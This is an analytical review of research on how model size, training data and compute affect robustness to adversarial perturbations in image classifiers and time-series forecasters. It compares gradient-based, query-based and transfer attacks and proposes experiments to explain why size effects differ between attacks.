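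The effect of size may depend more on the attacker's choices. BASES succeeded against Swin-L only 1.26% of the time when all its surrogates were undefended, but 12.55% of the time when Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates. The success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. At the original success rates, a larger model had little room to do better.

Square uses no surrogates and succeeded often enough for a decline to show. But doubling the size of these models had only a small effect even under AutoAttack, whose success rate fell by 7% of its original value for ConvNeXt and 4% for Swin. The same proportional declines would have brought Square's success rate to 8.25% on ConvNeXt-L and 8.34% on Swin-L. The actual rates were about 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference of roughly a dozen of the 3,900 or so test images that these models classify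 correctly. The results therefore barely distinguish between size having no effect on Square and having the same proportional effect as on AutoAttack.

### Scaling up adversarial training

Larger models also do better elsewhere on the leaderboard. RobustBench lists four sizes of classifier from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), all trained with the same number of synthetic images. From smallest to largest, their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.7%, 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6%. The last step, from a 70-layer network to a 106-layer one, raised robust accuracy slightly but didn't improve clean accuracy.

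Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained much larger models, with up to a billion parameters. They used vision transformers (ViTs) in sizes B, L, H and g, from smallest to largest. To save compute, they trained first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. The table shows their results under 20 steps of PGD. The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies.

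| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Implied attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3M | 73.0 | 52.5 | 28.1 |
| ViT-L | 1.3M | 74.8 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
| ViT-H | 1.3M | 76.5 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| ViT-L | about 13M, longer training | 77.2 | 58.3 | 24.5 |
| ViT-H | about 13M, longer training | 79.0 | 60.5 | 23.4 |

When trained on 1.3 million images, ViT-H had slightly higher robust accuracy than ViT-L, but only because it was better on clean images. The attack succeeded slightly more often against ViT-H. With ten times as many images and longer training, ViT-H was better on both measures. Extra capacity therefore seems to help only when there is enough training data.

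Wang and colleagues then trained the two largest models on more than a billion images. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, ViT-g reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% and ViT-H reached 69.8%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. Both had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, so the 1.2-point difference between them came entirely from resistance to the attack. Training ViT-g took 60% more compute.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to separate the benefits of size and data. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and fitted a formula to the results:

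loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. A larger model reduces only the first term, and more data reduces only the second. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, although better synthetic images can lower it.

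According to the formula, a larger model can do worse when compute is fixed because each training image takes more compute to process, so the developer has to use fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter network trained with about the same compute, had reached 70.69%. With more compute, they trained a larger network that set a record of 73.71%.

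A later comparison by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar result. After 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, ViT-L had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the smaller ViT-B (72.17% against 71.31%). But each training step took about three times as long on ViT-L. When they trained ViT-B for three times as many passes, which took about as long as the ViT-L run, it reached 72.52%. Their best result, 74.97%, came from training ViT-L for 10,000 passes.

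Most of these comparisons support the claim that larger models are more robust for the same training data and number of passes, but not for the same training compute, which is the comparison that matters to a developer with a fixed budget.

### Rising costs and a possible ceiling

Each further gain also takes much more compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying their size, data and training method. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute.

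This estimate probably understates what developers can achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, and their runs covered only a hundredfold range of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues later got better results by using far more data and choosing model sizes more carefully.

But Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level, even with unlimited high-quality data, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

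The test itself may be the cause. At a budget of 8/255, an attack on a robust model can change a small image so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these images invalid because they showed no clear object or seemed to show an object from another class. The team estimated average human accuracy at about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly. This estimate is rough because there were only three human judges.

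### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the RobustBench leaderboards has slowed. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest model listed was from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads the CIFAR-10 table, and a 2023 model leads the CIFAR-100 table with 42.67% robust accuracy.

However, the leaderboard understates what larger models have achieved. It doesn't list Wu and colleagues' 74.97% on CIFAR-10, and the top ImageNet result in Bunzel's survey was 62.12%, well below the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues had reported two years earlier. Even the 62.12% may be too high, because that model uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Another MeanSparse model scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the method.

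Researchers also still rely on older models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, the same two designs Djilani and colleagues had tested.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that using extra compute when answering can make vision-language models more robust if their training prepared them to use it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies the Pythia text classifiers again and finds that larger ones need less compute for adversarial training relative to the compute used to pretrain them.

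Neither line of work tests forecasters. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' size comparison after their adversarial fine-tuning would show whether adversarial training makes larger forecasters more robust than smaller ones, as it does for image classifiers.

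## Does extra capacity create more directions to exploit?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trend under PGD occurs because extra capacity increases "the number of exploitable directions in the input space". They don't test this, and taken literally it can't be right. Every model in the size comparison received 128 readings, and an attacker can raise or lower each one separately. That gives 128 independent directions, however many parameters the model has, and every other perturbation is a combination of these.

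The length of the forecast further limits the number of directions an attacker can exploit. When a perturbation is tiny, the change in each forecast step is approximately a weighted sum of the changes to the readings. An 8-step forecast has 8 such sums, and a perturbation for which all 8 are zero has almost no effect. At most 8 independent directions therefore matter, or 48 for the longest short-term forecasts in the study, regardless of model size.

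The hypothesis must instead be about how forecasts respond to perturbations. In larger models, the same perturbation might have a greater effect on the forecast, more of the available directions might have a substantial effect, or damage might grow faster than the perturbation does.

### The first-order formula

Close to the original input, a perturbation changes the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , where gᵢ is the gradient entry for reading i and δᵢ is the change to that reading. If the budget lets the attacker change each reading by up to ε, the best choice is to move every reading by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Reading i then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and the total is

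largest increase in loss ≈ ε · ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d| )

for an input of d readings. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this along with the versions for other norms. Under an ℓ₂ budget, for example, the largest increase is ε times the ordinary length of the gradient.

Suppose two models each take four readings. Model A responds strongly to one reading and ignores the rest, while model B responds moderately to all four:

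| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8) |
| Every reading may change by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| ℓ₂ budget of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Only one reading may change, by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Model B has more exploitable directions, but it is the more vulnerable model only when the attacker can change every reading, as in Zhang and colleagues' size comparison. Even then, spreading a gradient of fixed length evenly over 128 readings, instead of concentrating it on one, increases the sum of its absolute values by a factor of only √128, or about 11. Any larger first-order difference must come from a longer gradient.

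The formula has to be adapted for forecasting, because the untargeted attacks in the study pushed the forecast away from the clean forecast. At the clean input, the squared distance between the two forecasts has zero gradient, so the formula predicts no damage. (For the same reason, an attacker who uses squared distance has to start PGD from a slightly perturbed input.) Applying the formula to the forecast instead of the loss solves this problem. An attacker can shift one forecast step by at most about ε times the sum of that step's absolute sensitivities to the readings.

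The formula also ignores curvature. Suppose that changing every reading by t in the worst direction raises one model's error by 2t and another's by 2t + 10t². Their gradients are identical, and at t = 0.01 the errors rise by nearly the same amount, 0.020 and 0.021. At t = 0.5, they rise by 1 and 3.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order effects explained much of the damage to image classifiers, but they tested changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or roughly 0.025 standard deviations of their data. The forecasting size comparison allowed changes of 0.5 standard deviations for series scaled to a variance of 1. That is about 20 times as large, so curvature could matter far more there.

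### What to measure at each size

To test the steepness version of the hypothesis, researchers would sum the absolute sensitivities on the same series for every model size in a family. To test whether larger models have a greater number of steep directions, they could square that sum and divide it by the sum of the squared sensitivities. This ratio, which is 1 for model A and 4 for model B, acts as an effective number of readings. To test for curvature, they could compare the actual damage with the first-order prediction as ε grows.

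Zhang and colleagues computed gradients to find the most sensitive readings, but they don't report how large the gradients were at each model size.

A test that needs less compute follows from work on restricted attacks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) ran PGD on image classifiers but let it change only a random subset of the input values. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the attack's success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the share of the input it could change. Changing a random quarter of the values by up to 4 units worked about as well as changing all of them by up to 1. The first-order formula predicts this, because a random quarter of the gradient's entries contributes, on average, a quarter of the sum of their absolute values. Success dropped significantly only when the share fell below about 10%.

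One could compare two attacks on forecasting models: changing the most recent quarter of the readings by up to 1, and changing all of them by up to 0.25. At first order, the two do equal damage if the model is equally sensitive to every reading. The first does more if sensitivity is concentrated in the most recent quarter, up to four times as much if that quarter has all of it. Zhang and colleagues used both budgets in their main experiments but only one when comparing model sizes. Running both at every size would show whether larger models spread their sensitivity more widely across the input.

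### Input length and parameter count

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' main theorem is about the length of the input. For example, a single unit might add up d inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. Developers usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the output has about the same spread for any d. The absolute weights then add up to about d × 1/√d = √d, which is about 11 for an input of 128 readings and 23 for an input of 512. First-order damage is proportional to this sum, so quadrupling the length of the input doubles the damage.

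They prove that the same growth occurs in networks with many layers. Neither width nor depth affects it, because wider layers start with smaller weights, which exactly offsets the larger number of paths through the network. According to this theory, an untrained model with more parameters does not have larger input gradients than a small one.

The proof assumes random starting weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Transformers depend on these, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the forecasters.

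Training could also undo the result, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs at several sizes, enlarging them from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels. The gradients still grew with √d, although strong adversarial training removed the effect. The experiment supports an effect of input length, but it can't test the effect of model size because every network had the same number of parameters.

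This theory explains at most part of the effect of input length in the forecasting study. It predicts that going from 128 to 512 readings would double the error under PGD, but the error rose more than sevenfold.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that when they kept training a classifier after its training loss had reached its minimum, accuracy on new images improved a little, but the gradients became much steeper. This could support the capacity hypothesis, because larger forecasters might become steeper in the same way if they fit their training data more closely. Part of the effect may be specific to classifiers, though, since doubling a classifier's final scores makes its loss steeper without changing any predicted label. Training wouldn't reward a forecaster for doubling its output, because the forecast would then be wrong.

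### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

The best-known theorem about size and robustness favours larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d inputs, more closely than the noise in the data should allow. In other words, the model has memorised some of the noise. They prove that its Lipschitz constant, which measures its steepness, must be at least of order

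√( n·d / p )

multiplied by a factor that depends on how much noise the model has memorised. With a million examples of 100 inputs each, this expression is 10 for a model with a million parameters and 1 for a model with 100 million. A small model that memorises noise has to be steep, while a large one can do it smoothly.

The bound follows from a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that contain random noise. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn, the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so at least one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging shows that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

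The theorem sets a minimum steepness but no maximum, so a model with a billion parameters can still be as steep as a tiny one. Pretrained forecasters also may not meet the theorem's conditions. It requires independent examples, but training windows cut from the same series often overlap. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the theorem does not apply if training stops before the model memorises noise. They also measure steepness in the ℓ₂ norm, although they expect a similar law for ℓ∞.

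Bubeck and Sellke roughly compare their law with results from real networks, and they call the comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Their law suggests that 1 to 10 million are necessary. For ImageNet it suggests 10 to 100 billion, far more than the billion-parameter vision transformers that later set records on it.

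Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about how the inputs are distributed. They prove a weaker minimum steepness of order √(n/p), and a second minimum of order n^(1/d) that does not depend on the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, the second minimum for a billion examples is about 1.2 if the inputs vary in 128 independent ways, and about 63 if they vary in only five. Windows of electricity demand that repeat the same daily pattern may be closer to five than to 128, in which case a forecasting model that memorised noise would have to be steep at any size.

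Smoothness on the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new data either. More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Order Matter* that a smooth model that has memorised noise must have a higher loss under attack on new examples than on its training examples. If the noise has variance 0.25, the training error is 0.04 and an attack can move the output by at most 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.16. But the same formula gives 0.21 with no attack, so the guaranteed gap comes from memorising noise, not from adversarial weakness.

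### How many directions matter in a trained network

A small subspace can contain much of what an attack exploits. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, studied one network trained on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They took the change that each ReLU layer made to the signal and passed it backwards through the weights of the earlier layers, which gave one input direction per layer. The network has seven ReLU layers, counting four that come from rewriting its pooling steps as ReLUs.

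Johnson and Rim then attacked the network with AutoAttack, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the image's ℓ₂ norm. The attack lowered accuracy by 28.01 percentage points. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the drop shrank to 9.20 points. Removing seven random directions instead only reduced the drop to 25.42 points. They conclude that the seven directions account for roughly two-thirds of the adversarial effect.

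The random directions are a weak control. Seven random directions out of 784 contain, on average, only about 9% of a perturbation's length, so removing them barely shortens it. The seven special directions probably contain much more, and a smaller perturbation does less harm whatever its direction. This effect is strong in Johnson and Rim's own results, where AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 11.08 points when its budget was a quarter smaller. Shrinking each perturbation to the length left after removing the seven special directions would have been a fairer comparison.

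Each direction was also a poor attack on its own. Moving an image along one of them at a time, by up to three times the budget, caused errors on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

The method produces one direction per nonlinear layer, so the count rises with depth but not width, regardless of how vulnerable the network is. The count of seven therefore doesn't measure how many weaknesses the network has. Johnson and Rim mention an earlier estimate that adversarial perturbations for MNIST occupy a subspace with tens of dimensions. Neither figure comes from a comparison of model sizes, which is needed to test the capacity hypothesis.

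These small counts are compatible with Godfrey and colleagues' successful attacks in random subspaces. A gradient projected onto a random tenth of the dimensions keeps about a third of its ℓ₂ length (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). An attacker restricted to that tenth can therefore still exploit a single steep direction, but needs a perturbation about three times as large.

### Interference between crowded features

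A rival explanation is that models are vulnerable because they have too little capacity. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that networks represent more features, such as "has wheels" or "is furry", than they have dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. If a network stores three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, strengthening one by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change the network's answer through unrelated features.

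To test this, they trained small networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, while squeezing the information through two or five hidden dimensions. The table shows the accuracy under attack, in per cent, with the number of classes in brackets:

| Classes per hidden dimension | 2 hidden dimensions | 5 hidden dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 (2) | 92.0 (5) |
| 2 | 75.8 (4) | 87.2 (10) |
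| 3 | 31.0 (6) | 59.0 (15) |
| 4 | 11.1 (8) | 33.5 (20) |

Increasing the number of classes per dimension made the networks much easier to attack. At the same number of classes per dimension, the wider network did better in three of the four rows. The benefit of width is much clearer when the total number of classes is similar. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions. For a fixed set of features, extra capacity therefore made these networks more robust, the opposite of what the forecasting hypothesis predicts.

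However, Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to learn more features as well, so crowding could persist at any size. Their theory therefore can't be used to make a firm prediction about larger forecasting models without measuring how fast the number of features grows with model size.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer, of two to ten dimensions, near the end of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Widening it from two dimensions to ten raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but raised accuracy under PGD only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They describe adversarial robustness as "decoupled from capacity" and take this as support for the interference explanation. But interference between the classes fell by about four-fifths over the same range. If it were the main cause of the vulnerability, robustness should have improved much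 more. Instead, the implied attack success rate rose slightly, from 80% to 85%.

In any case, this experiment provides little evidence about model size, because the wider layer added only about 3,000 weights to a network with tens of millions.

Another experiment by Stevinson and colleagues shows why parameter count is a poor guide to how many dimensions a model uses. Without a narrow layer, the transformers could use 384 dimensions before the final classification. But 95% of the variation fitted into 29 dimensions when they were trained with a mild penalty on large weights, and into 6 with a strong one. Two forecasting models of different sizes might therefore use different numbers of dimensions because of their training settings rather than their parameter counts.

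### Capacity and in-context learning

Another theorem links capacity to robustness directly, but for a different kind of attack. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu analyse in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. They prove that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the dimension of each attention head. Quadrupling m therefore doubles the guaranteed tolerance. In simulations that departed from the theory's ideal conditions, tolerance grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

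The model in the proof has a single layer of simplified attention and solves linear regression problems. The adversary changes the distribution the problems come from, for example by moving the average of the true regression weights, rather than altering individual numbers in the input. The setting is somewhat similar to forecasting, because a forecasting model also infers a pattern from the numbers it receives. But a model could perform well on unfamiliar kinds of series and still overreact to small changes in the last few readings.

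### Does better forecasting require steeper gradients?

None of this theory shows that adding parameters makes a forecaster steeper. The most plausible route is through what larger models learn. A model that ignores its input can't be attacked, and a model that picks up more patterns has to respond to more of what it reads. Three simple rules for forecasting 8 steps ahead from 128 readings show how far this can go:

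| Rule | Largest shift in the forecast | Effective number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | ε | 1 |
| Extend the line through the last two readings | 17ε | 2 |
| Extend the best-fitting line through all 128 readings | about 1.8ε | about 90 |

The second rule forecasts 9 times the last reading minus 8 times the one before it, so its factor is 9 + 8 = 17. If a small model learned to repeat the last reading and a larger one learned to extend the latest change, the larger model would be much more vulnerable, as Zhang and colleagues found. But if the larger model learned to fit a trend to the whole input, it would be only slightly more vulnerable than the small one.

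The trend fitted to all the readings is also the rule with the most directions to exploit. An attacker can usefully change almost any reading, but each one has little influence. The number of exploitable directions can therefore rise while vulnerability falls, so the hypothesis has to rely on steepness or curvature to explain greater vulnerability.

Real forecasters don't seem to need steep responses to be accurate, since UniTS forecast about as well as TimesFM on most of the study's datasets and was far harder to attack with PGD. It is not yet known whether larger models within a family tend to learn steeper responses. The most direct test would be to measure their sensitivities at each size.

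## Why would the size effect vanish under query-based attacks?

Zhang and colleagues found that vulnerability generally rose with model size under PGD but had no clear relation to size under SimBA, a query-based attack. If larger forecasters respond more steeply to their inputs, queries should expose this as well as gradients do, because hiding the gradient from an attacker doesn't make a model less steep.

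### The same steepness under both attacks

The puzzle is clearest in a linear model, whose forecast changes by a fixed amount for each unit change in a reading. By the first-order formula, PGD moves the forecast by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. SimBA, when it changes one reading at a time, moves each reading one step in the direction that helps the attack, so it moves the forecast by the step size times the same sum. A larger model that is 30% more exposed to PGD should therefore also be 30% more exposed to SimBA.

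Suppose all 128 readings have the same gradient entry, s. PGD moves every reading by the full budget of 0.5. SimBA makes one pass with steps of 0.05, and can't make a second because it uses no direction twice. The forecast then moves by these amounts:

| | Smaller model | Model 30% steeper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.5 per reading | 64s | 83.2s | 19.2s |
| SimBA, 0.05 per reading | 6.4s | 8.32s | 1.92s |

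The ratio is 1.3 in both rows, but the difference is ten times smaller under SimBA, so variation between datasets could hide it. TimesFM's RED under SimBA, for example, ranged from 0.96 to 3.99 across the eight datasets.

The step of 0.05 is an assumption, since Zhang and colleagues give that step size for PGD and ZOO but none for SimBA. With steps of 0.5, one pass of SimBA would do as much damage as PGD in this example, and the difference between the models wouldn't shrink. Their main SimBA scores also come from wavelet directions instead of single readings. That changes the sum, but a model with every gradient entry 30% larger would still be 30% more exposed.

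The way the study measures damage can make a small difference disappear. The attacker pushes the forecast away from the clean forecast, but RED depends on the distance from the actual outcome. Suppose s is 0.1 and the clean forecast misses the outcome by 1. SimBA moves the smaller model's forecast by 0.64, so the miss becomes 1.64 if the push is away from the outcome and 0.36 if it is towards it. The attacker doesn't know the outcome, so suppose both are equally likely. The average miss is then still 1, and the average RED is 0. The steeper model's forecast moves by 0.832, and its two possible misses, 1.832 and 0.168, also average 1. Under PGD, the forecasts move by 6.4 and 8.32, far enough to overshoot the outcome when pushed towards it, and the average REDs are 5.4 and 7.32.

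Real forecast errors vary from step to step, so some of the difference would still show. But SimBA's mean RED was below 1 for four of the six models, which suggests that it often moved forecasts by amounts comparable to their clean errors. Measuring how far each forecast moved from the clean one would avoid the problem.

### What 500 queries can buy

Zhang and colleagues compared model sizes using only SimBA, but the 500 queries they allowed ZOO show how little a few hundred queries can do. To estimate a complete gradient by forward differences, an attacker queries the model once at the current input and once for each reading, with only that reading raised slightly. For 128 readings, that takes 129 queries, so 500 queries are enough for three complete gradients. Three steps of 0.05 move each reading by at most 0.15. PGD can reach the 0.5 bound in ten steps of the same size, which leaves another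 290 steps for improving the perturbation. This comparison assumes that the step and the bound are in the same units, as they are for a series scaled to a variance of 1.

The attack may have completed even fewer steps. The paper's main text describes a forward difference, but its appendix describes a central difference, which takes two queries per reading. Each gradient would then take 256 queries, so 500 queries would allow only one complete step.

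ZOO can also waste its first step. At the clean input, the attacked and clean forecasts are identical, so any change increases the distance between them. Forward differences give every reading a positive slope, so ZOO raises all the readings, even if their effects on the forecast cancel out. As with PGD, starting from a slightly perturbed input avoids this. SimBA doesn't have this problem because it tests each change on top of those it has already kept.

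Estimating as many gradients as PGD used would take 300 × 129 = 38,700 queries, about 77 times ZOO's budget. But a small query budget alone can't remove the size effect, because in the linear model a 30% difference in steepness remains 30% whether the attack takes three steps or ten. Something else has to make the weaker attack less sensitive to size, such as how RED is measured or the shape of the model's response.

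### Curvature, masking and different models

Curvature could explain why the size effect vanishes. In the earlier example of two models with the same gradient but different curvature, changing every reading by 0.5 did 3.5 times as much damage to the more curved model. Changes of 0.05 would do only 25% more damage to it. If larger forecasters are more curved, the difference in damage between large and small ones would be much smaller under an attack that makes only small changes.

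SimBA can also miss damage that requires changing several readings together. Suppose the loss rises by 10 × δ₁ × δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to two readings. Starting from the clean input, SimBA changes the first reading, but the loss doesn't change in either direction, so it drops that reading. The same happens with the second, and the attack fails. If PGD starts with both changes at 0.01, it gets a positive gradient for each. It then increases both changes to 0.5, which raises the loss by 2.5.

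Some evidence suggests that image models don't have strong curvature. When Guo and colleagues moved an image along random directions, ResNet-50's confidence in the correct label fell almost linearly with step size, on average. However, they tested one direction at a time, which wouldn't reveal drops in confidence that depend on combining several directions.

The relative effect of the two attacks varied widely among the forecasters in the 2025 study. The ratio of mean RED under PGD to mean RED under SimBA was about 15 for TimesFM, 7 for UniTS, 2.3 for Moirai and 0.4 for TimeMoE. Given such large differences between designs, two sizes of one design could plausibly also respond differently to the two attacks.

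Gradient masking, which probably weakened PGD against TimeMoE, could also explain the contrast if it hid more of the weaknesses in smaller models than in larger ones. The contrast could also be noise, since each family has so few sizes.

The two comparisons may cover different models, since only the SimBA comparison could include Chronos and its five sizes. If vulnerability didn't rise with size in Chronos, including it could turn a trend in the other families into "no clear correlation". Chronos also sorts input values into bins, so some small SimBA steps may have no effect on it. A fair comparison would use only the families that both attacks can target.

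### Do larger models take more queries to attack?

Larger models might also be harder to attack with queries because the attacker has more to learn about them. Głuch and Urbanke study this through query complexity, the smallest number of queries that lets an attacker do at least half as well as the best white-box attack. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training method, but not the training set, so it doesn't know exactly which classifier the training produced.

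Attacks provably take more queries when a classifier's mistakes vary more from one training set to another. Suppose no fixed plan for perturbing inputs works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training could produce. The attacker then has to use the answers to queries to choose a plan, and q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases. An attack that works reliably therefore needs at least about 20 queries, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

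In one of their examples, two classes of points lie on parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary depends on where the examples happened to fall. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier trained on the same data has a straight boundary. An attacker can locate two points on it by repeatedly halving an interval, and the number of queries this takes doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

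If larger forecasters have more complicated responses that vary more between training runs, they could take more queries to attack. At a fixed query budget, this could cancel out the effect of their greater steepness, so size would appear to make no difference. This protection would weaken as the attacker made more queries.

However, more parameters don't always make a boundary more complicated. Głuch and Urbanke also analyse a network with one hidden layer that squares its signals. With 500 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, it has 500,002 parameters, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. Doubling the hidden units almost doubles the parameter count, but the boundary is still an ellipsoid in 500 dimensions. They expect an attacker could succeed with on the order of 500² queries, because about that many numbers describe the ellipsoid. They say the link between query complexity and parameter count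 is still being worked out.

Under this theory, larger models' greater accuracy gives them little extra protection. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need rises as the error rate falls, provided that the errors don't occur in predictable places. But the relationship is logarithmic, so if everything else stays the same, reducing the error rate tenfold adds only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, queries to that number. The theory also assumes yes-or-no answers, while a forecaster returns 8 to 48 numbers per query in the study's short-term tests. The theory could explain the flat SimBA result, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

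### Why input length matters more than parameter count

The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient depends on the length of the input. Chen and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient by central differences takes 536,406 queries. A forecaster with an input of 128 readings needs 256 queries, whether it has 8 million or 710 million parameters. Each query takes more compute on the larger model, but the service that runs the model does that computation. With an input of 512 readings, a budget of 500 queries is too small for even one complete gradient by forward differences.

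Attackers can use fewer queries by searching fewer directions. Chen and colleagues optimise a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to cover the whole image, which reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a complete gradient to 6,144. The smaller search space may contain no successful attack, so they increase the resolution when progress stalls.

Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off with SimBA. On ImageNet, restricting the search to smooth waves reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582. But when the goal was a particular wrong label, the restricted attack had still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, smooth waves gave no advantage. They took a median of 312 queries, compared with 297 for single pixels.

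A forecaster's input is even shorter, which may be why smooth waves were the least effective of the three sets of SimBA directions that Zhang and colleagues tested. The choice of directions could also hide an effect of size. For example, if a larger model is unusually sensitive to sharp changes from one reading to the next, PGD can exploit this but an attack limited to smooth waves cannot.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

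Comparing models at a single query budget can be misleading. Guo and colleagues plotted SimBA's success against the number of queries for three image classifiers. Single-pixel attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded almost every time within 6,000 queries, but on Inception v3 some images took more than 10,000. By 20,000 queries, the attack had a high chance of success on all three networks. A test at 20,000 queries might show almost no difference between the networks, even though a test at 6,000 would show a clear one.

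For forecasters, researchers could plot damage against queries for every size in a family and continue until the curves level off. They already have the weights, so they can run tens of thousands of queries on their own computers. They would have to let SimBA reuse its directions, since it would otherwise stop after 128. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | What the experiment would show |
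|---|---|
| Too few queries | A gap between sizes appears as queries increase and approaches the gap under PGD |
| Curvature | PGD also shows little effect of size when its perturbations are small |
| Gradient masking | Query attacks eventually do more damage than PGD, especially to the smaller models |
| Noise | The ranking of sizes changes between repeated runs or groups of series |
| Different models | The two attacks agree once they cover the same families |

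The curvature test needs the least compute. Researchers would limit PGD to perturbations as small as those SimBA produced, then compare the model sizes again. If the trend disappeared, attack strength would explain the contrast better than access to gradients does. The same curves would help interpret Djilani and colleagues' flat black-box results for defended image classifiers.

### Transfer attacks

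Transfer attacks aren't limited by query budgets, but they can fail even against a very steep model if the surrogate differs too much from it. *GENADA* (2026), which introduces an attack on time-series classifiers, notes that a surrogate should be trained on the same data as the target and ideally share its architecture and training settings.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the weak transfer they found between forecasters as a sign that each model fails in its own way. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) had already reported that attacks built on a model of single series didn't transfer to a related model that forecasts several series together. But better attack methods can improve transfer. In tests on four forecasters, the attack introduced in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* increased the targets' errors by nearly twice as much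 as the next-best method.

Attacks transfer much better when the target shares weights with a public model. Developers often build an image classifier by adding a few layers to a pretrained backbone and training the result on their own task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 such classifiers from 21 backbones and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogates and targets.

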